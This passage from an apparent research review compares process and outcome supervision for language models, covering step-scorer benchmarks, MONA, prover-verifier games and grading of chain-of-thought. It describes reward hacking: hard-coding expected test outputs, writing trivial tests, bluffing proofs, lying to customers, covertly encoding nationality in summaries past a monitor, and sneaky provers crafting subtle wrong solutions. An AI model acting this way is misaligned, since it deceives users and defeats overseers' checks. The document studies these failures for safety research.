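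Zou and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the scorer fixed and changing the policy. They trained each of two 7-billion-parameter policies twice, once with checked answers alone and once with step scores added. The weaker policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the stronger was a model that had learned to imitate R1. The table averages their results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and a set of graduate-level science questions.

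| Policy | Answers alone | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | With the trace-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% |

Both scorers helped the stronger policy more. The older scorer added 2.2 points to the stronger policy and 0.8 to the weaker one, while the trace-trained scorer added 5.0 and 3.8. On MATH500, the trace-trained scorer raised the stronger policy from 89.6% to 94.8%, halving its errors.

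Two policies are weak evidence of a trend, and the scorer had the same number of parameters as both of them. Gan and colleagues saw the reverse in answer selection, where a PRM trained on PRM800K helped on average but did worse than a random pick on the policy that imitates R1. The difference between the two results is consistent with old scorers being poorly suited to new reasoning, and it is evidence against the idea that strong policies leave no room for a scorer to help.

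The evidence is weaker for policies as strong as R1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B tied with voting at that level, but it was trained mainly on final responses, and the tests had 30 problems or fewer. We could find out whether the 2023 advantage returns by training a scorer on long traces until it evaluates solutions at least as accurately as R1, then using it to choose among R1's 64 attempts at each of the 366 competition problems.

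## Beyond mathematics problems with checkable answers

A wrong step in a competition problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns only from answers also learns to avoid wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected process and outcome supervision to differ more outside mathematics, where a model may get a better result by behaving badly. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might manipulate users into giving higher ratings.

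As a general rule, they recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback everywhere else. Chip design suits outcome feedback because software can calculate a layout's power consumption and area, while judging the designer's steps would take detailed expert knowledge. Answering questions from documents calls for process feedback, since people can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

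Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative therefore depends on whether a bad process raises the measured score. If it doesn't, outcome and process supervision push the policy the same way, and the tax depends on learning speed and the cost of labels. If it does, outcome supervision teaches the bad process and the process-supervised policy scores lower, so the tax looks positive even if that policy does the job better.

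### Three invented cases

Suppose outcome training always produces whichever way of working scores higher, and process training produces the honest way because a judge recognises dishonest steps. Each policy makes 100 attempts.

- A policy writes proofs, and a grader passes or fails each one. The honest policy proves 30 theorems and admits failure on the rest. The bluffing policy proves only 20 and writes polished arguments with gaps in them for the other 80, and the grader misses half of the gaps.
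- A sales assistant earns a reward for every purchase. The honest assistant sells to 20 customers, one of whom returns the product. The dishonest one tells customers, falsely, that the price goes up tomorrow. It sells to 30, and 15 of them return the product.
- A programming model has to pass tests that it can read. The honest model writes 70 working programs. The dishonest one writes 50, and for the other tasks it writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

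| Case | Measured result: honest | Measured result: dishonest | Tax by that measure | Real result: honest | Real result: dishonest | Real tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 30 accepted | 60 accepted | +30 | 30 valid | 20 valid | −10 |
| Sales | 20 sold | 30 sold | +10 | 19 kept | 15 kept | −4 |
| Programs | 70 pass | 100 pass | +30 | 70 work | 50 work | −20 |

Better measurement can remove the conflict. If the grader missed fewer than one gap in eight, the bluffing policy would score below 30 and outcome training would favour honest proofs. Tests that the model can't read would remove the conflict in programming. An answer key in mathematics has the same effect as a more accurate grader, because a habit such as adding trips to crates loses reward over many problems.

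The negative figures in the last column also depend on the judge. If the judge can't check whether the price really goes up tomorrow, it may approve the sales assistant's false claim, and process training then teaches the same lie.

### Agents that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, compares PRMs and ORMs on questions that need a chain of tool calls. Its benchmark has 485 questions and 11 tools, including a search engine, a calculator, a stock-price service and Python. People checked the questions, the answers and 1,731 individual steps.

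GPT-4o produced the training labels by judging the steps that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote and correcting the bad ones. Nath and colleagues then trained copies of the Llama model as an outcome reward model and several process reward models. Each reward model had to pick the best of 30 trajectories (full sequences of thoughts, tool calls and results) for each question.

When choosing among trajectories from the original Llama model, the best PRM picked a correct one for 42.7% of the questions and the ORM for 23.9%. With trajectories from a version fine-tuned on the corrected examples, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM. Both leads are much larger than the 5.8 points in OpenAI's selection test. The PRM was also ahead when both scorers were trained on only 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

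But the PRM's lead depends heavily on how it combines the step scores. The table gives its accuracy on the fine-tuned model's trajectories under four rules.

| Score for the whole trajectory | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

The ORM would have beaten the PRM under three of the four rules for combining step scores, including the product, which OpenAI used. The PRM's accuracy also depended on what counted as a step. It was 60.3% when the PRM learned from labels on whole steps, including the tool's response, but 45.7% when it learned from labels on the parts of each step without the response. Nath and colleagues measured all these accuracies on ToolComp itself, so reporting the best combination favors the PRM. An ORM gives one score per trajectory and has no such rule to choose.

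The difference arises because agents recover from mistakes. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong company's share price, notices, and then finds the right one. Its steps score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Another agent makes no obvious mistake but misreads its last result and answers wrongly. Its steps score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The average, the product and the lowest score all rank the second agent higher, and only the highest score ranks the first agent higher.

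The highest-score rule is very different from what OpenAI intended, because one excellent step can outweigh several bad ones. The best-scoring step also tended to come late in the trajectory, when the tools had returned most of the information. A score for a late step that includes the tool's response is close to a score for the outcome. So the experiment is good evidence that step labels are useful training data for a scorer, but it doesn't show that choosing trajectories with sound steps throughout gives better answers.

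ToolComp also shares the favourable feature of mathematics, since its questions have answers that a program can check and a bad search rarely helps find them. Across 16 commercial and open models, the ability to tell a corrected step from a faulty one had a correlation of 0.63 with final accuracy. Nath and colleagues didn't train a policy on the scores, and their main comparison doesn't include a majority vote.

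### Medical questions and reading comprehension

In medicine, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained policies and compared step rewards with a matched run on answer rewards. The policies search a medical library before answering an exam-style question. Clinicians helped write criteria for five stages: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. An automatic procedure cut the original 26 criteria to 15 by merging those that overlapped and dropping those that nearly every solution met or nearly every solution missed.

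A language model then judged each step only on the criteria that applied to it. For example, a search earned credit for acquiring evidence but not for assessing the final decision. Training compared each step's score with the scores of steps taken in similar situations and added the result, with a weight of 0.05, to the usual comparison of final answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The policies in the last two columns first imitated worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

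| Reward in training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Answer, plus one process score per solution | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Answer, plus a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without imitation, step scores improved on answer rewards by 6.8 and 4.7 points. These gains average about 5.8 points, which matches the paper's abstract, though its introduction gives 10.8. After imitation, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.1 points. Those policies may have already learned some of the same behaviour from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which were complete examples of searching and reasoning.

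Most of the improvement came from crediting the right step. When Zhang and colleagues gave the whole solution a single process score, accuracy barely rose without imitation training and fell after it, because the score could penalize a good early search for a poor judgement later. In mathematics, applying averaged PRM scores to a whole solution had also done worse than using answer rewards alone.

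The larger policy's gain is less specific to medicine than it looks, because more than half of it comes from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On a set of general health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. The smaller policy improved on all seven benchmarks. No run used step scores without answer rewards, and the answer-only runs were not given extra compute to match the judging model's.

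A second experiment extends the hybrid approach to correct answers that vary in wording, which an exact comparison would often mark wrong. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small policies on reading comprehension and medical questions without human step labels or a separate reward model. The policy first sees the question with its correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning towards it. The method then uses the chain that makes the correct answer most probable as a reference.

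It then scores the policy's ordinary attempts against that reference. The score for each part of an attempt is how much higher the log-probability of the rest of the reference is when the model reads the attempt so far than when the attempt is masked. If the log-probability is −12 with the real text and −15 with the masked text, the score is 3. Later parts count for more, so an early mistake that the policy corrects lowers the overall score less. Like VeriGate in mathematics, the method uses these scores only when every attempt in a group fails.

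The 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered 70.7% of the reading comprehension questions correctly, compared with 68.4% when trained the same way without step scores. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 77.3% and 74.4%. On the medical questions, the smaller policy scored 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for the best outcome-based method and 21.8% for the untrained model. With 2,000 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the medical result is weak.

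The same experiment shows that an outcome measure outside mathematics can be much less reliable than an answer key for arithmetic. A small model trained to check answers approved 27.0% of the untrained policy's medical answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o each approved 19.2%. After a policy had trained on the small checker's verdicts, the checker approved 27.5% of its answers and GPT-4o approved 17.2%. One run is too little to prove that the policy had learned to get the checker to approve wrong answers, and the checker already approved more answers than the other two models before training began.

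### Step scorers away from mathematics

A PRM trained on mathematics may be of little use in other fields. On MR-Ben, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in solutions from several fields, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics but averaged 28.2 across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. Pisano and Navigli reported these scores while testing whether their million step labels from planning puzzles would help.

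| Training data for the scorer | Base model | Average outside mathematics | With planning labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.6 | 18.4 |

The labels helped in every case, although the puzzles contain no biology or medicine. In a sample of 100 judgements, Pisano and Navigli found that the new scorers were better at catching invalid assumptions and badly formulated problems, as well as slips in calculation. They suggest that scorers learn this from planning puzzles because every move has explicit preconditions. Even so, the best average in the table is below 36, and the test measures only how well a scorer finds errors. It includes no ORM and no policy, so it can't show whether step supervision has a negative tax in these fields.

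The puzzle labels also make the line between process and outcome less clear, because each label applies to a single step but depends on which outcomes remain possible after it. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, pushing a box into an empty corner is a legal move, but the box can never leave. The planning program gives such a dead end 0.25 out of 1 because it can compute the consequences.

### Proofs

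A proof has no final number to compare with a key, so a developer has to reward something else. DeepSeek-AI, which had trained R1 on checked answers, observed that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and approved obviously flawed ones. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

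Mathematicians scored the first proofs, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. DeepSeek-AI therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

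The proof-writing policy also has to judge its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy and honesty of its self-assessment. If the proof follows the required format and the stated reasons are sound, the reward is as follows:

| Proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
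| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Rigorous | 0 |

A bluff gets no reward unless it fools the verifier, while an honest admission gets a little, so the bluffing policy in the invented case would lose its advantage once the verifier was good enough. To keep the verifier ahead of an improving policy, DeepSeek-AI ran many analyses of each new proof and made training labels from the flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed. These automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training.

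This method falls between outcome and process supervision. The policy gets one score for the whole proof, which doesn't show where an error is, but the score depends on whether every step is correct. In OpenAI's smaller experiment, the outcome reward model trained on similar judgments of whole solutions came second, behind the process reward model.

DeepSeek-AI's policy solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It also scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. These results took a great deal of compute. For each problem, the policy started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then wrote 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds.

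DeepSeek-AI doesn't report how its model compares with one trained on final answers from the same starting model, with the same compute, and tested on proofs by the same graders. It did compare single attempts with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier was the judge, and those models differ in many other ways. Rewarding rigour has therefore worked for proof writing, but how much capability it sacrifices, if any, is unknown. Researchers have continued to develop such verifiers, including *ProofVerifier* (2026), a framework for checking proofs in ordinary language.

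A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and proof written in a precise language and accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. A developer who rewards accepted proofs is using outcome supervision, since the policy gets only a yes or no at the end. But acceptance also means that every step is valid, so a proof with a wrong inference can't earn a reward by luck. When the checker rejects a proof, it usually reports where the error occurred, which gives the developer a step label with almost no extra work.

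With a checker, process and outcome supervision differ mainly in whether training uses the location of the error. The argument that process supervision is safer is somewhat weaker, because outcome supervision no longer rewards invalid reasoning. But the checker can't tell whether the formal theorem matches the question people meant to ask, so a policy that translates its own problems could prove something easier. The checker can also accept a valid line that uses the wrong idea. If the courier problem defines the number of crates as 2 × 2, the checker accepts "crates = 2 + 2" because it is true. It would reject adding instead of multiplying in a theorem about any number of trips and crates.

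### When the better policy scores worse

Checkers and answer keys work because they are hard to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied rewards that a policy can fool, and compared two ways of training on the same step rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all later ones. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits it only with its own reward. That reward can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later, so the policy can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible.

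In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. If thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA leaves the program's later result out of the reward for writing tests, so both kinds earn 0.9 and training doesn't favour the trivial ones.

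The experiment gave the same result. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to simple tests and a higher total reward, but the programs did badly on good tests the model had never seen. Training with MONA led to less reward but better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

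The sign of the tax T(B) here depends on what counts as capability. MONA's tax was positive when measured by the reward that training maximised, but negative when measured by the unseen tests. The comparison differs slightly from the one in OpenAI's claim, because both policies received step rewards and only the credit for later results differed. Step rewards alone therefore did not prevent the hacking.

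OpenAI's argument about adoption assumes that developers can see the gain. A company without held-out tests would see only that MONA lowered the reward, and would probably choose ordinary training.

Another experiment shows a loss that better tests would not remove. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the recorded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries, writing more doubtfully about some applicants than about others with identical finances, and a monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. It matched the recorded decisions less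 often than the ordinarily trained model, and a developer who forbids discrimination has to accept that loss.

MONA's protection disappeared when the approval came from results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task after each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The policy soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. Math-Shepherd's step labels come from results in much the same way. Such labels can improve a policy in mathematics, but in tasks where the policy can fool the reward, they would carry that flaw into the step scores.

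An honest overseer can also limit what a policy learns. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find it hard or impossible to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Go has a perfect measure of success, so process supervision would reduce capability there. MONA also can't stop a hack that fits into a single action, such as a program that prints the expected test outputs, unless the overseer notices it. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first and to keep MONA for more capable systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

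## Whether training on steps makes reasoning easier to read

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first, and a model is easier to monitor when people can follow what it writes. OpenAI hoped that step rewards would make models both more capable and easier to check, but its 2023 experiment did not train a policy on those rewards.

A solution can be correct without being legible. Trace error, which Uesato and colleagues measured at DeepMind, counts wrong steps, while legibility depends on how quickly and reliably a reader can find them. The £88 solution to the courier problem is wrong but legible, because anyone who works out 48 − 6 will see the mistake. A solution that reaches £84 by three different methods and abandons two others might contain only correct lines and still take minutes to check. Even correct, legible steps may not reflect how the model reached its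 answer, and the experiments below did not test whether they did.

### Accuracy and valid reasoning in a very small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports accuracy and the quality of the reasoning for the same policies. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with three kinds of reward:

- The step reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched the intermediate results in GSM8K's human-written solution. A rule did the matching, so there was no PRM for the policy to fool. Solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the human one lost some reward.
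- The answer reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- The mixed rewards were weighted averages of the other two.

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and examined the reasoning on 45 of them, split evenly between easy, medium and hard. They counted a trace as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps, even if its answer was wrong.

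| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the human solution | Difference from the human solution's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.0 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.5 steps |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.6 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.5 steps |

Training on steps alone produced the most accurate policy and the least valid reasoning. The paper's abstract claims that step rewards led to higher step validity than answer rewards and to solutions closer in length to the human ones, but the results above show the opposite for both.

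The step-trained policy's traces were valid on 10 of the 45 questions, and the answer-trained policy's were valid on 18. With so few questions, that gap is only about 1.9 standard errors. The researchers also trained each policy only once, so another run might have given a different order.

The step-trained policy tended to write too much, sometimes repeating steps or drifting away from the problem before returning to it. The reward may have encouraged this. For example, if the human solution to the courier problem has four steps and the policy writes four, three of which match, it scores 0.75. Adding two copies of a matching step would raise the score to 5 out of 6, or 0.83, if the rule counts the copies, and six steps is still within the length limit. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors, it found mostly contradictions and structural inconsistencies in the step-trained policy's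 reasoning, and mostly faulty derivations and arithmetic in the answer-trained policy's.

The share of matching steps fell from 0.79 before training to 0.64 after it, which is hard to explain because the training rewarded that share, apart from the length penalty. Either the 45 questions were unrepresentative, or the training did not optimise what the researchers intended. Both possibilities weaken the finding that step rewards damaged the reasoning.

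The 90/10 mixture did better than answer rewards on both measures, with about 7 points more accuracy and 27 valid traces instead of 18. No other result so far comes as close to the combination OpenAI hoped for. In one of the researchers' examples of the better reasoning, the problem asked how much crepe paper was needed for a rectangle of 20 by 15 feet. The policy trained on answer rewards calculated the area, 300 square feet, while the policy trained on the mixture added up the sides and got the correct answer, 70 feet.

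But the mixture hardly improved on the untrained model's 25 valid traces. The reasoning seems to have stayed about as sound as before while accuracy rose. The size of that rise is uncertain because the untrained model scored its 33.1% without instructions to reason step by step.

The result also depended heavily on the weights. An equal mixture reached 57.4%, and one with only 10% of the weight on steps reached 49.3%, worse than answer rewards alone. The researchers attribute the low score to conflicting signals, though with one run per setting it could also be chance. A developer could not have known in advance that 90/10 would work well.

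### Reasoning scored on its own training criteria

In the medical experiment, Zhang and colleagues also scored the policies' reasoning on the five stages, from asking a clear clinical question to assessing the decision. The table shows the average score across the stages, out of 100.

| Training | 1.7B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| Answers, plus one process score per solution | 40.0 | 42.2 |
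| Answers, plus a process score for each step | 47.4 | 50.7 |

For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.3. Step scores had also raised accuracy, so the two improved together. Zhang and colleagues report that clinicians who annotated individual cases also favoured the step-trained policies over baselines that only searched for evidence.

The scores are weak evidence about legibility because the policies had trained on the same criteria. That training could raise the scores without making the reasoning easier to read. Zhang and colleagues also did not report these scores for a policy trained only on answers. Some of the improvement might have come from answer rewards, which could teach a policy to search for evidence because searching helps it answer correctly.

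Better-rated reasoning doesn't always bring better answers. In the middle row, training with one process score per solution raised the reasoning scores by 7 or 8 points, but accuracy stayed within half a point of the result of training on answers alone. Scores for assessing the final decision also stayed very low. Even with step rewards, the larger policy scored 19.1 on that stage, up from 9.0 and above DeepSeek-R1's 14.6.

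### The cost of solutions that people can check

In a later study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured legibility with human readers on grade-school problems. The study used no step labels, so it does not test process supervision, but it does show how much accuracy a model can lose when trained for legibility.

The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on final answers alone. Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. With more training, accuracy eventually fell because solutions hit the maximum length.

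Human contractors then had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. Checking matters most on those problems, because the model's solutions to easy problems are usually correct.

The time limit probably exaggerates the loss. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, so readers given five minutes might have judged it as accurately as a short one. But reading time still matters to anyone who has to check many solutions.

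To recover legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one. The large model, the prover, writes solutions, and the small model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). They proved that, for idealised provers, both properties hold if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

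Training ran in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier provers, and then the prover trained against it. Both models started every round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

The prover's reward started from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its group. Solutions that scored below the average got −1, whether or not they were correct. The table applies this rule to four solutions to the courier problem, using invented scores that average 0.5.

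| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, reaches £84 | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Tangled, reaches £84 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Plausible, reaches £88 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonsense, reaches £10 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the tangled correct solution gets a lower reward than the plausible wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule, which puts being convincing ahead of being correct, because it made training converge better. Training worked less well when they tried a reward that put correctness first and gave every wrong solution in the helpful role the same low score. They suspected that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics, but they did not rule out poorly chosen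 settings.

Final answers supplied all the labels for correctness, so the verifier would learn to accept the lucky £84 solution that step labels would penalise.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more accurate, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

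Part of this tax may come from their method. The same model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because the two shared weights. Separate models might lose less accuracy. The gap also narrowed in later rounds, so it might be possible to reduce it further.

The verifier's size also affected the results. Training worked similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of that compute made training unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to follow. One as large as the prover gave strong performance but poor legibility, possibly because a large verifier can follow tangled solutions, so training does little to push the prover toward simple ones. If the same applies to step scorers, PURE's scorer, which was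 at least as large as the policies it trained, would do little to make their reasoning easier for people to follow.

Training for legibility also produced better deception. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers to see how long they took to find convincing wrong solutions. Verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, and after the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. But as training went on, the game's sneaky solutions had fewer and subtler flaws, and contractors found them harder to spot. That human test was a pilot with design flaws, so it is weak evidence, but it does show why a convincing style doesn't guarantee correctness, even when the style was meant to help readers.

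### Readability in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-AI ran into the same problem on a much larger scale with R1-Zero, whose reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It found that this slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people preferred to read the result.

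This is a small, direct loss in exchange for readability, although the reward concerns only the choice of language. A model can write a wrong step in perfect English, and a reader fluent in two languages might follow a mixed solution without trouble. The reward also differs from process supervision because it does not depend on whether any step is correct.

The finished models differ more than the language reward alone would suggest.

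| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 71.5% |

R1 was slightly better on the AIME and worse on the other two tests. The CNMO has only 18 problems, so the 9.3-point gap is less than two problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, so its 4.3-point gap, eight or nine questions, is somewhat more reliable.

These gaps don't measure how much readability alone lowers scores. DeepSeek-AI also trained R1 on readable worked examples, ran further reinforcement learning on checked answers, and added rewards for helpfulness and safety. Any of these stages could have changed the scores, as training on human preferences did for InstructGPT. To isolate the effect of readability, DeepSeek-AI would have had to run all of R1's training with and without the parts meant to make its reasoning readable.

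Readable reasoning also takes compute when the model runs. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model writing long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more compute for the same result. Leike's proposal to measure the performance tax in extra compute fits this case. A company answering millions of questions might reject the small model because of its cost, even if both models were equally accurate.

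The magazine also reports an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in September 2026, which found that newer models could increasingly solve hard tasks without writing down intermediate steps. OpenAI attributed the change to architecture, training methods and a desire to save compute, as well as to greater capability. This limits process supervision, because neither a person nor a PRM can label a step that the model never writes.

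### Graders that do not see the reasoning

OpenAI has since changed its advice on supervising reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. One is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. When a reward depends on the reasoning, training can teach a model to write what the grader likes, which makes the text less useful for monitoring the model.

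In 2023, OpenAI argued that rewarding the steps was safer because it would shape the reasoning. It now considers it safer to leave the reasoning alone, for much the same purpose of letting people oversee the model. A developer who follows this guideline can't use a PRM, an automated grader that reads the steps, to reward a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. On a strict reading, the guideline would also rule out DeepSeek-AI's language reward, since a program has to read the reasoning to count the words.

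If leaving the steps ungraded is the safer choice, a developer who does so gives up the 1.4 to 5 points that step rewards added in the matched tests. That loss would be a positive alignment tax, whereas under OpenAI's 2023 argument the same difference would have been a negative one.

Forgoing step rewards may sacrifice almost no capability in the largest models, if DeepSeek-AI was right that process reward models bring them little benefit for the compute. The weaker the case that step rewards improve capability, the easier it is to forgo them, which OpenAI now considers safer.

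It is less certain how much harm grading the reasoning does. OpenAI discovered that graders in some of its reinforcement learning had seen the reasoning by accident. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The finding is reassuring about accidental exposure, but a PRM that scores every line would probably put far more pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI also described its guidelines as current practice that it expects to revise, so the ban looks more like a precaution than a response to measured damage.

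The guideline still permits several forms of step supervision. A PRM can choose among finished solutions, as in OpenAI's 2023 experiment. If a developer then fine-tunes the policy on the chosen solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, the PRM's scores still influence the model. For agents that use tools, a grader could reward the searches and calculations without reading the reasoning. MONA's overseer could likewise approve or reject an action without reading the reasoning. The same guidelines advise developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments, which graders can often do from the model's actions alone.

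The most useful distinction is between reasoning and explanation. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the policy wrote one text that served as both. With models like R1, a developer can leave the reasoning trace ungraded and apply step labels to the separate response. Kirchner and colleagues suggested similarly separating a model's reasoning from its proof of correctness to reduce the legibility tax. The model could then reason in whatever way solved the problem, and training would make only the proof easy to check. DeepSeek-AI's proof-writing model shows that developers can reward the rigour of a finished argument, but no one has yet measured how much accuracy such a system would lose compared with one trained only on answers.
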